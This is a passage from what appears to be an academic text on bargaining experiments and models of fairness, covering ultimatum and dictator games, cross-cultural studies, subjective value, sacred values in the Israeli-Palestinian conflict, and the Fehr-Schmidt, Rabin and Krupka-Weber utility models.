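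*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) notes that when proposers had earned their role, they made lower offers and responders accepted them. Greater greed among proposers would not explain why responders accepted less. Both sides seem to recognise a rule that someone who has won a position may keep more of the money.

Proposers may have lowered their offers only because they expected this tolerance. Hoffman and colleagues tested this by running the same experiment as a dictator game, in which the buyer had to buy at any price. The quiz still lowered what sellers gave away (p = 0.01), so fear of refusal can't be the whole explanation. With the quiz and the market wording together, only 4% of sellers left the buyer $4, and none left $5.

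Hoffman and colleagues suspected that people were partly trying to look good to the experimenter, who could see every choice. They also worried that telling winners they had earned a right hinted that they should use it. So they ran another dictator game in which nobody could trace a decision. Each person privately opened an envelope, took out some of its contents and returned the rest. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, but a few held only slips, so an envelope returned without money did not show that someone had been selfish. About two-thirds of the 36 people left no money, and only four left $3 or more.

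They concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from concern for what others may think, rather than from a private taste for fairness. On that view, proposers also want other people's good opinion, and an earned role lets them keep more without losing that good opinion. However, *Dictator Game Giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) found no evidence that being observed by the experimenter mattered, and suggested that dictator experiments disagree because their written instructions differ. The effect of an earned role has better support than the effect of secrecy, since Hoffman and colleagues cite two other teams that obtained similar results for earned roles by different methods.

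### An offer from a person or from chance

Responders also care about who or what chose an offer. Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept in an ultimatum game. The average was $2.91 if the other player had chosen the split and would keep the rest, $2.08 if an uninvolved third person had chosen it, and $1.20 if a chance device had.

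Expectations about the other side's next move cannot explain the gap, because the responder moves last. The money at stake in accepting or refusing is also the same in all three cases. The most likely explanation is that the responder's goal changes. A responder who faces a greedy proposer may want to deny them the money, but has nobody to punish when chance sets the terms. A rule about how people should treat each other could have the same effect if it does not apply to a wheel or a draw. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

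The average minimum was $1.71 higher, or about 17% of the sum, when a self-interested person chose the division than when chance did. People stated these minimums in advance. In the ultimatum results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, responders were less willing to accept offers when they had to commit themselves like this, so all three averages may be too high, but that would not explain the differences between them. The average was still above a dollar when chance chose the division and nobody was to blame, so some people seem to dislike very unequal divisions however they come about.

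### Friends and strangers

In *The Effect of Friendship on Personal Business Transactions*, Jennifer Halpern (1994) asked people what prices they would name when buying from or selling to a friend or a stranger. Sellers asked friends for less, and buyers offered friends more. She attributed this to a script, a shared idea of how a sale between friends should go.

David Mandel (2006), in *Economic Transactions among Friends*, found that buyers and sellers were not equally generous to friends and that friendship did not bring their prices into agreement. A seller who asks for $120 and a friend who insists on paying $180 still have to haggle, with the seller arguing for the lower price and the buyer for the higher one. This result fits two people who each want to be kind better than two people applying a shared pricing rule, who should name similar prices. But both studies relied on hypothetical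 sales, so participants could name generous prices without giving up any money.

Real friends also expect to meet again, so one may offer the other a discount in the hope of getting something back later. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009) separated this motive from affection in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*. They had people in real social networks decide how much to give to friends and to strangers, and the friend would find out who had made the decision in only some cases. People gave 52% more to friends than to random strangers even without the prospect of a return. The prospect of future dealings added another 24% when a gift was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver.

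Most of the extra generosity therefore reflects a different goal, and a smaller part reflects beliefs about what the friend will do later. This is the clearest case of a relationship changing what people want, although the participants were giving money away rather than bargaining over it. It is uncertain how much of the 52% would carry over to a sale, where a friend can also refuse or make a counter-offer.

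### Bargaining in four countries

Comparing societies is harder because an experimenter cannot randomly assign people to a country. Translations, currencies and the people running the sessions may also differ. In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) dealt with this by running both an ultimatum game and a market game in each city. In the market game, several buyers competed to trade with one seller, and prices converged on the theoretical prediction in every city. If the students in one city had misunderstood their instructions or cared less about the money, the market results should have differed too.

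The ultimatum results did differ between cities. In Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, proposers most often offered half, even after ten rounds with changing partners. In Jerusalem the most common offer fell to about 40%, and Tokyo was in between. Responders in the places with lower offers were more willing to accept them, so talks did not fail more often there. If the Jerusalem students had simply been tougher bargainers, their responders should have rejected more offers. Roth and colleagues took this to mean that the cities differed in what people considered a reasonable offer.

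Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, explain the main features of the same data by modelling the players' goals differently. In their model, a player's utility depends partly on the other player's earnings, and the weight on those earnings can differ by country and role. They find that responders in all four countries would, on average, prefer the proposer to earn less. Different rules or different goals can therefore account for the offers and refusals. To choose between these explanations, we would need to observe the same people in other situations, where a concern about the other side's earnings should still affect their choices but a rule for dividing money might not apply.

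The differences are also modest, with the highest and lowest common offers about 10% of the total sum apart, and they may not extend beyond these groups of students. When Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled ultimatum games from many countries, they found regional differences in how responders behaved but not in what proposers offered. Standard measures of national culture explained almost none of the regional differences.

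### Fifteen small-scale societies

Henrich and colleagues studied 15 societies of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. They had 564 pairs play a single anonymous ultimatum game for at least a day's local wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia. University students usually offer 40% to 45% on average.

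Refusals also varied. Machiguenga responders turned down only one offer, though more than three-quarters of offers were below 30%. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 24% of all offers. Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

To find out whether beliefs about refusal could explain the offers, Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned proposers the most in each society, given what responders there actually refused. For instance, if responders always accept 40% and accept 10% two-thirds of the time, both offers earn the proposer 60% of the sum on average. Average offers were higher than the most profitable one in every society where they could make this calculation, but in about half of those societies the gap could have been due to chance.

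Risk aversion does not explain how much proposers offered. It would account for offers among the Shona of Zimbabwe only if proposers valued a 50% chance of $9 the same as a certain 4 cents. Pessimism about which offers would be refused explains the offers better. In six societies, the average offer was just above the highest offer that proposers could reasonably have feared would be refused.

Beliefs might therefore explain much of what proposers did. In dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse, the Orma of Kenya gave 31% of the sum on average, the Hadza 20% and the Tsimane of Bolivia 32%. These figures are 70%, 60% and 86% of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game. Most of the offer remained when refusal was impossible, and fear of refusal may account for the rest.

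Some of the remaining behaviour resembles local rules for sharing. When a Lamalera crew brings in a whale, a designated person divides it into set portions for the crew and others in the community, and most Lamalera proposers split the money equally. In Au and Gnau villages, accepting a large gift creates a heavy obligation to repay it, possibly at a bad time or with political support. People there often turn down such gifts, which may be why they refused offers of more than half the money from a stranger. These parallels are persuasive in some cases, but the researchers drew them after seeing the results and did not test whether players had the local custom in mind.

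Across societies, offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. Rankings of the societies on these two factors together accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The rankings were subjective, since field researchers made them by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until each was satisfied with the position of the society they had studied. Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell whether market life makes people offer more or whether the influence runs the other way.

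The same factors did not explain what individuals offered. Wealth, schooling, age, sex and paid work were not consistent predictors, and group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. A society's average offer is therefore a poor guide to what any one member will propose.

Differences in method are another reason for caution. In Lamalera, players divided cigarettes instead of cash, and responders reacted to offers that the researcher had made up. Among the Aché of Paraguay, the researcher explained the game by comparing it to sharing meat. But Joseph Henrich found large differences even when he used the same procedure in several places. Average offers were 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles. Closeness to the experimenter probably does not explain the gap, because the students knew him personally,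 as many of the villagers did, and still behaved much like other American adults.

The Achuar and Quichua live in the same Ecuadorian community and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. With only about 15 proposers in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

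Offers also varied within a single society. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in the smaller camps. Hadza move between camps often, so upbringing probably does not explain the difference. People in a large camp may expect more refusals, follow a stricter rule about sharing or care more about their reputation, but the offers alone do not show which.

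## Goals other than the best terms

Offers alone rarely show why people made them, so some researchers have asked bargainers what they wanted. In *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006), 103 people each recalled one personal and one business negotiation from the past year. They were students, members of the public, and union and management negotiators. They listed everything that had mattered to them and rated each item's importance from 1 to 7.

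The answers fell into 20 categories, from money and delivery times to saving face and religious duty. The terms of the deal came up most often, but half of the participants did not list them. Those who listed them rated them about as highly as their other goals (5.38 versus 5.31 in business negotiations).

The survey probably understates how much terms matter. It defined a negotiation as any situation in which people have to communicate with someone else to reach a goal, which covers getting one's father to listen as well as buying a car. People may also be more willing to say they care about morality than about money.

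### Subjective value

Curhan and colleagues call the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation its subjective value. To find out how the 20 categories fit together, they wrote two examples of each on cards and asked 15 negotiation specialists to sort the 40 cards into piles of similar items. The specialists' piles pointed to four groups. Curhan and colleagues then drafted questions for each group, tried them on business students and kept the best four per group, which gave a questionnaire with 16 questions:

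- Terms: whether people are satisfied with their own outcome and with how it compares with the other side's, whether they feel they lost, and whether the terms meet a standard such as precedent.
- Self: whether they lost face, kept to their principles, behaved appropriately and came away feeling competent.
- Process: whether the other side listened and considered their wishes, whether the process was fair, and how easy it was to agree.
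- Relationship: whether they liked and trusted the other side, and whether the talks left the two on good terms and with a foundation for the future.

The questions about terms measure how people feel about a deal, which can differ a lot from how good the deal is. When 104 business students negotiated a simulated sale of recycling equipment, their satisfaction with the terms correlated only weakly with the points they earned (r = 0.25), so points accounted for about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Scores on the other three parts of the questionnaire did not correlate significantly with points. Outside a classroom, people have even less information for judging a deal, because they seldom learn what the other side would have accepted. Curhan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who set themselves higher targets got better terms but were less satisfied with them.

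Weeks later, the students rated their earlier partners as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Those who had reported more subjective value gave their partner higher ratings, while their points made no difference. This link is partly expected because the questionnaire covers whether people trust their partner, but it does show that the answers predict choices with real consequences.

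*Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) compared subjective value with economic terms in job-offer negotiations. A year later, employees who had gained more subjective value were more satisfied with their jobs and their pay, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of the three.

An employer who listens during the talks probably also treats staff well later, so the survey can't establish that the negotiation itself made people more satisfied. Little other research exists to check it against. In *Job Offer Negotiations*, Chapman, Corner and Miles searched for studies from 1965 to 2015 and found only 24 that added specifically to knowledge of pay and job-offer negotiations.

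People might also value goodwill only for what it brings them later. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those with greater subjective value after the first round got better economic results in the second, both for themselves and for the pair, even after controlling for first-round results. A bargainer who cares only about money therefore has a reason to stay on good terms. But that motive cannot fully explain why people value goodwill, since they also give more to friends who will never find out who sent the money.

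If a seller wants the buyer to leave content, a modeller can include that in the seller's utilities, but goals about the process are harder to add. Nash's bargaining problem includes only the possible outcomes, so a price of $150 is the same agreement whether the parties reached it in a friendly chat or after an hour of contempt. To distinguish the two, the modeller would have to list every combination of a price and a way of reaching it.

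### Worse deals for the sake of a relationship

When a seller gives a friend $30 off, the friend gains the $30 that the seller loses. But people who are close can also agree on a deal that leaves both with less than they could have had. Curhan and colleagues illustrate this with O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, in which a poor husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the other a present, only to find that the present they receive is useless without what they sold.

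The same thing can happen in an ordinary negotiation. Suppose two friends who share a flat have to decide who gets the larger bedroom and who gets the parking space. The bedroom is worth $80 a month to the first friend and $40 to the second, and the parking space is worth $20 to the first and $60 to the second. If each takes what they value more, the first gains $80 a month and the second gains $60. If they swap every month so that neither seems greedy, each gains an average of $50. To find the better deal, they have to admit what they most want and press for it, which friends may be reluctant to do.

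Curhan and colleagues argue that negotiators often give up economic value in this way, knowingly or not, and that doing so may strengthen the relationship. Familiarity can also leave negotiators worse off before the talks start. Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000), in *Negotiation*, describe a 1996 study by Ann Tenbrunsel and co-authors in which people chose partners they already knew instead of looking for others who would have suited them better.

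But goodwill does not always reduce what a pair earns. In the two-round experiment, it was associated with higher joint gains. The friends in the flat lose out because they are reluctant to say what they want. Friends who talk frankly might find the better deal sooner than strangers.

Whether the flatmates have lost anything is also debatable. If they know about the better deal and still alternate because they want to be treated equally, they may be doing as well as they can by their own standards, and the Nash solution could select their arrangement once their utilities include the friendship. If they never noticed the better deal, they are losing $40 a month for nothing. Their dollar payoffs are the same in both cases, but someone could tell the cases apart by pointing out the better deal and seeing whether they take it.

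### Goals that form during the talks

The flatmates had their goals before they started talking. Other goals, such as repaying a kindness or punishing an insult, appear only because of something that happens in the negotiation.

It is easy to confuse a new goal with a better understanding of an old one. Bazerman and colleagues report that negotiators often wrongly assume the other side wants the opposite of what they want. A job candidate who wants to start early may offer to take less pay in return, then withdraw the offer on learning that the employer wants an early start too. The candidate behaves differently but has the same goals. Similarly, a bicycle buyer may realise halfway through that what mattered to him all along was having any working bicycle by Monday. By contrast, a buyer who turns against a seller after an insulting price has acquired a new goal.

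Two tests can help tell these apart. One is to pair the buyer with a different seller. A buyer who has come to understand his own needs better will take that understanding to the next seller, but he has no reason to punish the next seller for the first one's insult. The other is to remove the seller's chance to respond, as in a dictator game, and see whether the buyer still pays to make the seller worse off.

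Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, ran an experiment that allows both tests. They told 82 students that another person in the room had divided $5 with them, but a computer had actually given each student either $2.60 or 10 cents. The students then answered 12 questions about how to divide points with that person, knowing that one of their answers would count for real money. In one question they could take 480 points and give the other person 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80. Anyone who chooses the last option over the second gives up 60 points so that the other person gets 200 fewer.

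Students who had received 10 cents reported much more anger and less gratitude than the others, and these feelings were associated with more selfish and more spiteful choices. The other person could not respond to the division, so the choices reflect what the students wanted to happen to that person. Most students were still generous, with 52 mainly choosing the cooperative option and only seven the spiteful one.

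Next, the students prepared to negotiate a job contract as the recruiter and made an opening demand, which could be worth up to 5,200 points to them. Some expected to negotiate with the person who had divided the $5, and others expected someone new.

| Earlier share of the $5 | Average demand from the same person | Average demand from someone new |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 4,564 | 3,998 |
| $2.60 | 4,034 | 4,484 |

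Students who got 10 cents asked for more only from the person they blamed. If getting 10 cents had made them think that they needed money or that people in the room were stingy, they should have asked for more from everyone. The evidence is thin. Each group had about 20 students, and the difference for the same person only just reached significance on a one-sided test. The students' reported feelings also did not statistically explain their demands. Some students may have started high because they expected a stingy opponent to bargain hard, which would be a new belief. The choices about points are therefore better evidence of a new goal than the demands are. Mislin and colleagues report that in a second experiment, in which pairs went on to negotiate, earlier treatment also affected the bargaining and how people carried out the agreement.

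A defender of fixed goals could say that the insulted buyer always wanted to punish anyone who insulted him, and only learned during the talks that this seller had done so. Formal models of reciprocity describe him in roughly this way. This is coherent, but it makes his utility for each price depend on how the talks go, so nobody can write down the bargaining problem before the talks begin. If someone had asked the buyer for his goals in advance, he would probably have given a price limit and not mentioned revenge.

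An insult that angers someone can impair their understanding of the other side as well as change their goals. Bazerman and colleagues cite experiments in which angry people were more likely to reject profitable offers, which fits a wish to punish, and were worse at judging what the other side wanted.

### Three versions of a peace deal

A sacred value is something a person refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Psychologists call such an exchange a taboo trade-off. Sacred values don't have to be religious. For example, most parents would be outraged by an offer to buy their child, however large the sum.

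In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied taboo trade-offs in a real dispute by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, but some also said that no benefit to their own people, however great, could justify a compromise. Among the settlers, 46% took this absolutist position on giving up part of the Land of Israel. Roughly 80% of the refugees took it on the right to return to their former homes in Israel, and 54% of the students took it on both Jerusalem and the right of return.

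Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the first, their side made a painful compromise. The second added a material benefit. The third replaced that benefit with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side, which the researchers designed not to improve the practical terms. Each group received two such sets of deals, and all six deals involved a Jewish state and a Palestinian state side by side.

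| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic sacrifice by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but admits no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
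| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |
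| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for ten years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

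As bargaining theory predicts, opponents of the compromise who were not absolutists were less outraged and less supportive of violent opposition when the deal included an added benefit. But adding it increased absolutists' outrage and their support for violent opposition, even though in two of the deals the benefit was a life free from war.

Symbolic sacrifices by the other side made absolutists in all three groups less angry. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. If 20% would have reacted that way to the plain deal, about 11% would react that way to the deal with the symbolic sacrifice. The odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack also fell by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among settlers fell by three-quarters. For the students, Ginges and colleagues report a drop in anger but not in support for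 violence.

Greater optimism does not seem to explain this, because the symbolic sacrifices did not make people more confident that the deal would work. The researchers did not control who was an absolutist, so absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways. But the researchers assigned the three versions at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that the added benefits and the symbolic sacrifices caused the changes among absolutists. The survey measured reactions to imaginary deals, and someone who is less angry about a deal may still vote against it.

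### Why a strict refusal breaks continuity

Suppose a settler's best outcome is to keep the land and receive a dollar, her second best is to keep the land without the dollar, and her worst is to lose the land. The continuity condition requires some lottery between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. If her utilities are 1, 0.999999 and 0, she is indifferent when the lottery carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing the land, and she will accept the lottery if the risk is any smaller.

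No set of ordinary utilities can describe a settler who refuses to put the land at any risk for money, because she has no such point of indifference. If the lottery carries any chance of losing the land, she prefers the middle outcome. Otherwise she prefers the lottery, because it gives her an extra dollar.

It is possible to refuse every sum of money without breaking the condition. Suppose the land has a utility of 2, and m billion dollars have a utility of m/(m + 1), which rises with m but never reaches 1. No amount of money will buy this land. But the owner would risk it for money. A payment of $1 billion has a utility of 0.5, so she would accept it along with a chance r of losing the land as long as

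2(1 − r) + 0.5 ≥ 2,

or in other words up to a risk of 25%. The peace deals in the survey involved certain sacrifices and not small risks of one, so the absolutists' refusals do not reveal which kind of person they were.

### Priority orderings and constraints

One of the two common ways to model someone who accepts no risk is a strict priority ordering, in which she compares deals by the sacred value first and considers money only to break ties. If s is how much land a deal leaves her and m is the money, she prefers (s, m) to (s′, m′) when s > s′, or when s = s′ and m > m′.

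If the amount of land can vary continuously, no utility function can represent this ordering, even when outcomes are certain. For every amount of land, there would have to be a gap between the utility of that land alone and its utility with an extra dollar. These gaps could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more possible amounts of land than fractions, so the gaps cannot all exist.

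With a constraint, she rules out every deal that gives up the sacred value and then chooses among the rest in the usual way. The two models often lead to the same refusals, but they differ about gains. Someone with a strict priority would spend all her money to acquire one more square metre of holy land, or to slightly reduce a tiny risk of losing it. Someone with a constraint only has to avoid giving land up, and can spend her money on other things. The constraint model seems closer to how most people act on their principles.

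A constraint also fits more easily into bargaining theory than a strict priority ordering does. Suppose two siblings who have inherited a farm can reach three deals, with utility gains of (8, 8), (6, 6) and (4, 7). The Nash solution is the first, because its product of gains, 64, is the largest. If that deal would mean selling the family graves and one sibling rules this out, the solution becomes (6, 6). Both siblings then gain less, including the one who does not care about the graves. With a strict priority ordering, there may be no utilities to multiply, in which case the Nash solution would be undefined.

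The weakness of constraints is that they must specify how much risk is acceptable. A rule against any chance of losing the land would exclude almost every deal. A rule that permits risks below 1% would allow ten separate deals with a risk of 0.9% each, which together carry a risk of about 8.6%.

As it stands, neither model can explain why adding money made people in the survey angrier. If land has strict priority over money, the payment makes a deal that gives up the land slightly better. If keeping the land is a constraint, the deal is unacceptable with or without the payment. Ginges and colleagues suggest that people follow a moral rule against measuring sacred values in material terms, and that the payment violates it. A modeller could represent this rule by treating "we gave up the land" and "we sold the land" as different outcomes, with the second worse.

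To account for the symbolic sacrifices, the model needs another change. If recognition by the other side also counts towards the sacred value, it can make up for part of what the deal takes away. Ginges and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people were willing to trade one sacred value for another, and conclude that sacred values are not infinitely valuable. People do, however, refuse to trade them for money or comfort.

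### Bluffs and hidden prices

A constraint can be profitable, which gives people a reason to fake one. Suppose two parties who value money in proportion to its amount have $100 to divide. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them $50 each. If one convinces the other that his principles forbid him to take less than $60, the split with the highest product is now $60 for him and $40 for the other, so he gains $10.

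Political leaders have this incentive. In an interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and that negotiations over the right of return could follow. He may have been describing a sincere moral condition or asking for a concession before the talks began. For *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders in the conflict as well as surveying the three groups, to see how leaders compare with the public.

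Bluffing explains the survey results less well. The settlers, refugees and students were not negotiating with anyone, and someone holding out for a better offer has no obvious reason to be angrier when one arrives. Some may have hoped their answers would influence politicians, but that would not explain why only absolutists reacted badly to the added benefits.

It is harder to rule out that people would trade away a sacred value if they were offered enough. Ginges and colleagues report that participants in earlier laboratory experiments, mostly North American students, changed their supposedly sacred commitments fairly easily. This led some researchers to call such values "pseudosacred" and to argue that people give them up when keeping them would require a large enough sacrifice.

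If the absolutists simply had a very high price, a benefit that fell short of it should have left them unmoved or slightly less opposed, unless they found it insultingly low. A billion dollars a year is roughly $140 per person in a country of seven million. If the offer did insult them, their anger would be like that of the students who received 10 cents, and a much larger sum might have won some of them over. Each deal came with only one size of payment, so the survey can't show how opposition changes as the sum grows. The deals that offered peace and prosperity count against this explanation, since a life without war is a substantial offer, though people may not have believed the promise.

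Brain imaging offers indirect support for the view that people do not weigh sacred values against other things in the usual way. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports that supporters of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba had less activity in a brain region involved in deliberate control when making decisions about sacred values than about other values. The researchers consider this consistent with people weighing costs and benefits less when sacred values are involved. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that studies of this kind chose people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to others. Activity might also be lower in someone who would trade a sacred value for a good enough offer but finds the actual offer so poor that refusing takes no thought.

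## Putting fairness and norms into the utility function

Few bargains involve sacred values, so most behaviour in these experiments is compatible with ordinary utilities. The most conservative change to the standard model still assumes that people maximise utility, but changes what their utility depends on. Economists have done this by adding social preferences, meaning that people care about others' payoffs or intentions as well as their own payoff. A modeller can fit any result by adding enough preferences, so a fair test is whether the preference weights that fit one situation also predict behaviour in another.

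### Disliking unequal payoffs

In a much-cited version by Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, some people are purely selfish and others dislike unequal outcomes. If a person gets x and the other party gets y, the person's utility is

x − a(y − x) when the other party has more,

x − b(x − y) when the other party has less.

The number a measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and b measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is between 0 and 1 and no larger than a. Someone with a b of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Someone with a b of 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They put no upper limit on a. Someone with an a of 4 would pay $1 to make a richer partner lose $1.25.

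Suppose an ultimatum proposer offers a share s that is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Refusing leaves both with nothing and a utility of 0, so the responder accepts when

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

The smallest acceptable share is 20% when a is one third, 30% when a is 0.75, and one third when a is 1. It stays below half however large a is, so nobody in the model refuses an equal split.

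Each dollar the proposer gives away costs them a dollar and narrows the gap between the two players by two. A proposer with a b above 0.5 therefore offers half willingly. One with a lower b offers only enough to avoid a refusal, which may still be close to half if responders have a high a. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt pooled, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

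The same weights can produce ruthless behaviour in a market, so people can behave very differently in two situations without any change in their goals. Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four cities in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt show that this should happen however much the players dislike inequality. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, because someone else will trade if she doesn't. She can at least win some money and end up ahead of the losers by bidding slightly more than they do.

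The formula does not specify whom people compare themselves with or what they regard as an equal outcome. Fehr and Schmidt assume that laboratory players compare themselves with each other and take equal money as the standard, since the players are strangers and get their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, Fehr and Schmidt expect both choices to depend on social context and closeness. Proposers who earned their role by winning a quiz kept more of the money, and responders accepted this. To fit that result, a modeller has to choose a standard other than an equal split.

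### Unequal prizes in the ticket game

Take the ticket game with prizes of $5 and $20. Assume that the draw always pays exactly one prize, and that both players have an a of 0.5 and a b of 0.25. Their utilities are then:

| Who wins | $5 player's utility | $20 player's utility |
|---|---|---|
| The $5 player | 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 3.75 | 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 |
| The $20 player | 0 − 0.5 × 20 = −10 | 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 15 |

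If the $5 player gets a share x of the tickets, the expected utilities are

3.75x − 10(1 − x) = 13.75x − 10 for the $5 player,

15(1 − x) − 2.5x = 15 − 17.5x for the $20 player.

No agreement gives both a utility of 0, so the Nash solution maximises

(13.75x − 10)(15 − 17.5x).

This product is zero when x is 0.727 or 0.857, and it peaks at 0.792. The $5 player therefore gets about 79 tickets, close to the 80 that would equalise expected money. If the experimenters instead drew each prize separately, so that both players or neither could win, the same weights would give that player about 77.

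Inequality aversion therefore explains why informed $5 players got most of the tickets in some bargains. It can also explain why agreements stayed near 50-50 when players did not know each other's prizes, if they assumed the prizes were similar. Chips of unknown value made no difference because players could not use them to compare their monetary winnings.

It can also explain why informed $20 players did not reveal their prize. In this calculation, every ticket the $20 player gives up makes her worse off, whatever the value of her b. She concedes only because a $5 player who knows about the $20 prize would rather have no deal than accept fewer than 73 tickets.

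That threshold makes it harder to explain the other cluster of agreements, in which many informed pairs settled on 50-50. Those $5 players may have had weaker social preferences, but the solution is 63 tickets if both players have an a of 0.1 and a b of 0, so a population with a mixture of weights should have produced agreements spread between 50 and 80, not bunched near the two ends. The formula also doesn't explain why the groups that Roth and Schoumaker trained on different divisions kept to them when their prizes and information were the same, or why common knowledge affected how often the talks failed.

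### Repaying kindness and hostility

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends on who gets what, but not on how the division came about. In Blount's experiment, people wanted at least $2.91 of $10 when the other player had chosen the split and at least $1.20 when chance had. Solving the threshold formula for a gives s/(1 − 2s), so the $2.91 threshold implies an a of about 0.70 and the $1.20 threshold an a of about 0.16, and a single fixed dislike of being behind cannot produce both.

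Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, proposed that people like to help those who help them and harm those who harm them. In his model, a player judges the other player's kindness by comparing what he gives her with what he could have given her. She gains utility from answering kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn $3 each, two defectors earn $1 each, and a lone defector earns $4 while the other player gets nothing. Maya expects Tom to cooperate and thinks he expects the same of her. He could give her $3 by cooperating or nothing by defecting, so the midpoint is $1.50. By cooperating, he gives her $1.50 more than the midpoint, which is half of the $3 range, so we can score his kindness as ½. Maya's own kindness is ½ if she cooperates and −½ if she defects.

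In a simplified version of the model, Maya adds the product of the two kindness scores to her money. That product is ¼ if she cooperates and −¼ if she defects, so defecting loses her ½ a point of fairness and earns her an extra dollar. If a point is worth $1 to her, she defects. If the payoffs are a tenth as large, defecting earns her only 10 cents more but still loses her 50 cents' worth of fairness, because the kindness scores don't depend on the size of the payoffs. She then cooperates, and Tom can reason the same way. Rabin found more generally that fairness matters most when the material payoffs are small.

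But even in the small game, both players may defect. If Maya expects Tom to defect because he expects her to, his kindness is −½, and hers is too if she defects. The product of the two is again ¼, and she earns more money than she would by cooperating. The same two people can therefore end up in mutual kindness or mutual hostility, depending on what they expect from each other, and a name such as "Community Game" might influence which.

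Rabin's model fits the gap in Blount's results, because a chance device has no intentions to reward or punish. It doesn't explain why people still wanted $1.20 when chance made the offer, but a dislike of inequality does.

Rabin's model is also harder to use, because Maya's utility depends on what she thinks Tom thinks she will do. A modeller can't write down the utilities of the possible agreements without knowing those beliefs. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions are important but leave them out of their formula, partly for this reason. They also note that Rabin's model covers only two-player games, so it can't handle a market with nine competing proposers.

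### Paying to act appropriately

Another approach is to attach utility to the act itself. A social norm is a shared standard of conduct in a kind of situation, upheld by other people's approval and disapproval. In Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a person's utility depends on money and on how appropriate other people consider the action:

utility = money + w × N

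Here N runs from −1 for a very inappropriate action to 1 for a very appropriate one, and w is how much the person cares about a one-point difference. (Krupka and Weber also allow the value of money to rise unevenly.)

Suppose the bicycle's seller has a w of $50 and can ask for $180 or $120. Among strangers, people might rate the two prices 0.3 and 0.5, which makes them worth $195 and $145 to her, so she asks for $180. Among friends, the ratings might be −0.9 and 0.9. The higher price is then worth $135 and the lower one $165, so she asks for $120. She cares about money and norms to the same degree in both cases, but a different norm applies.

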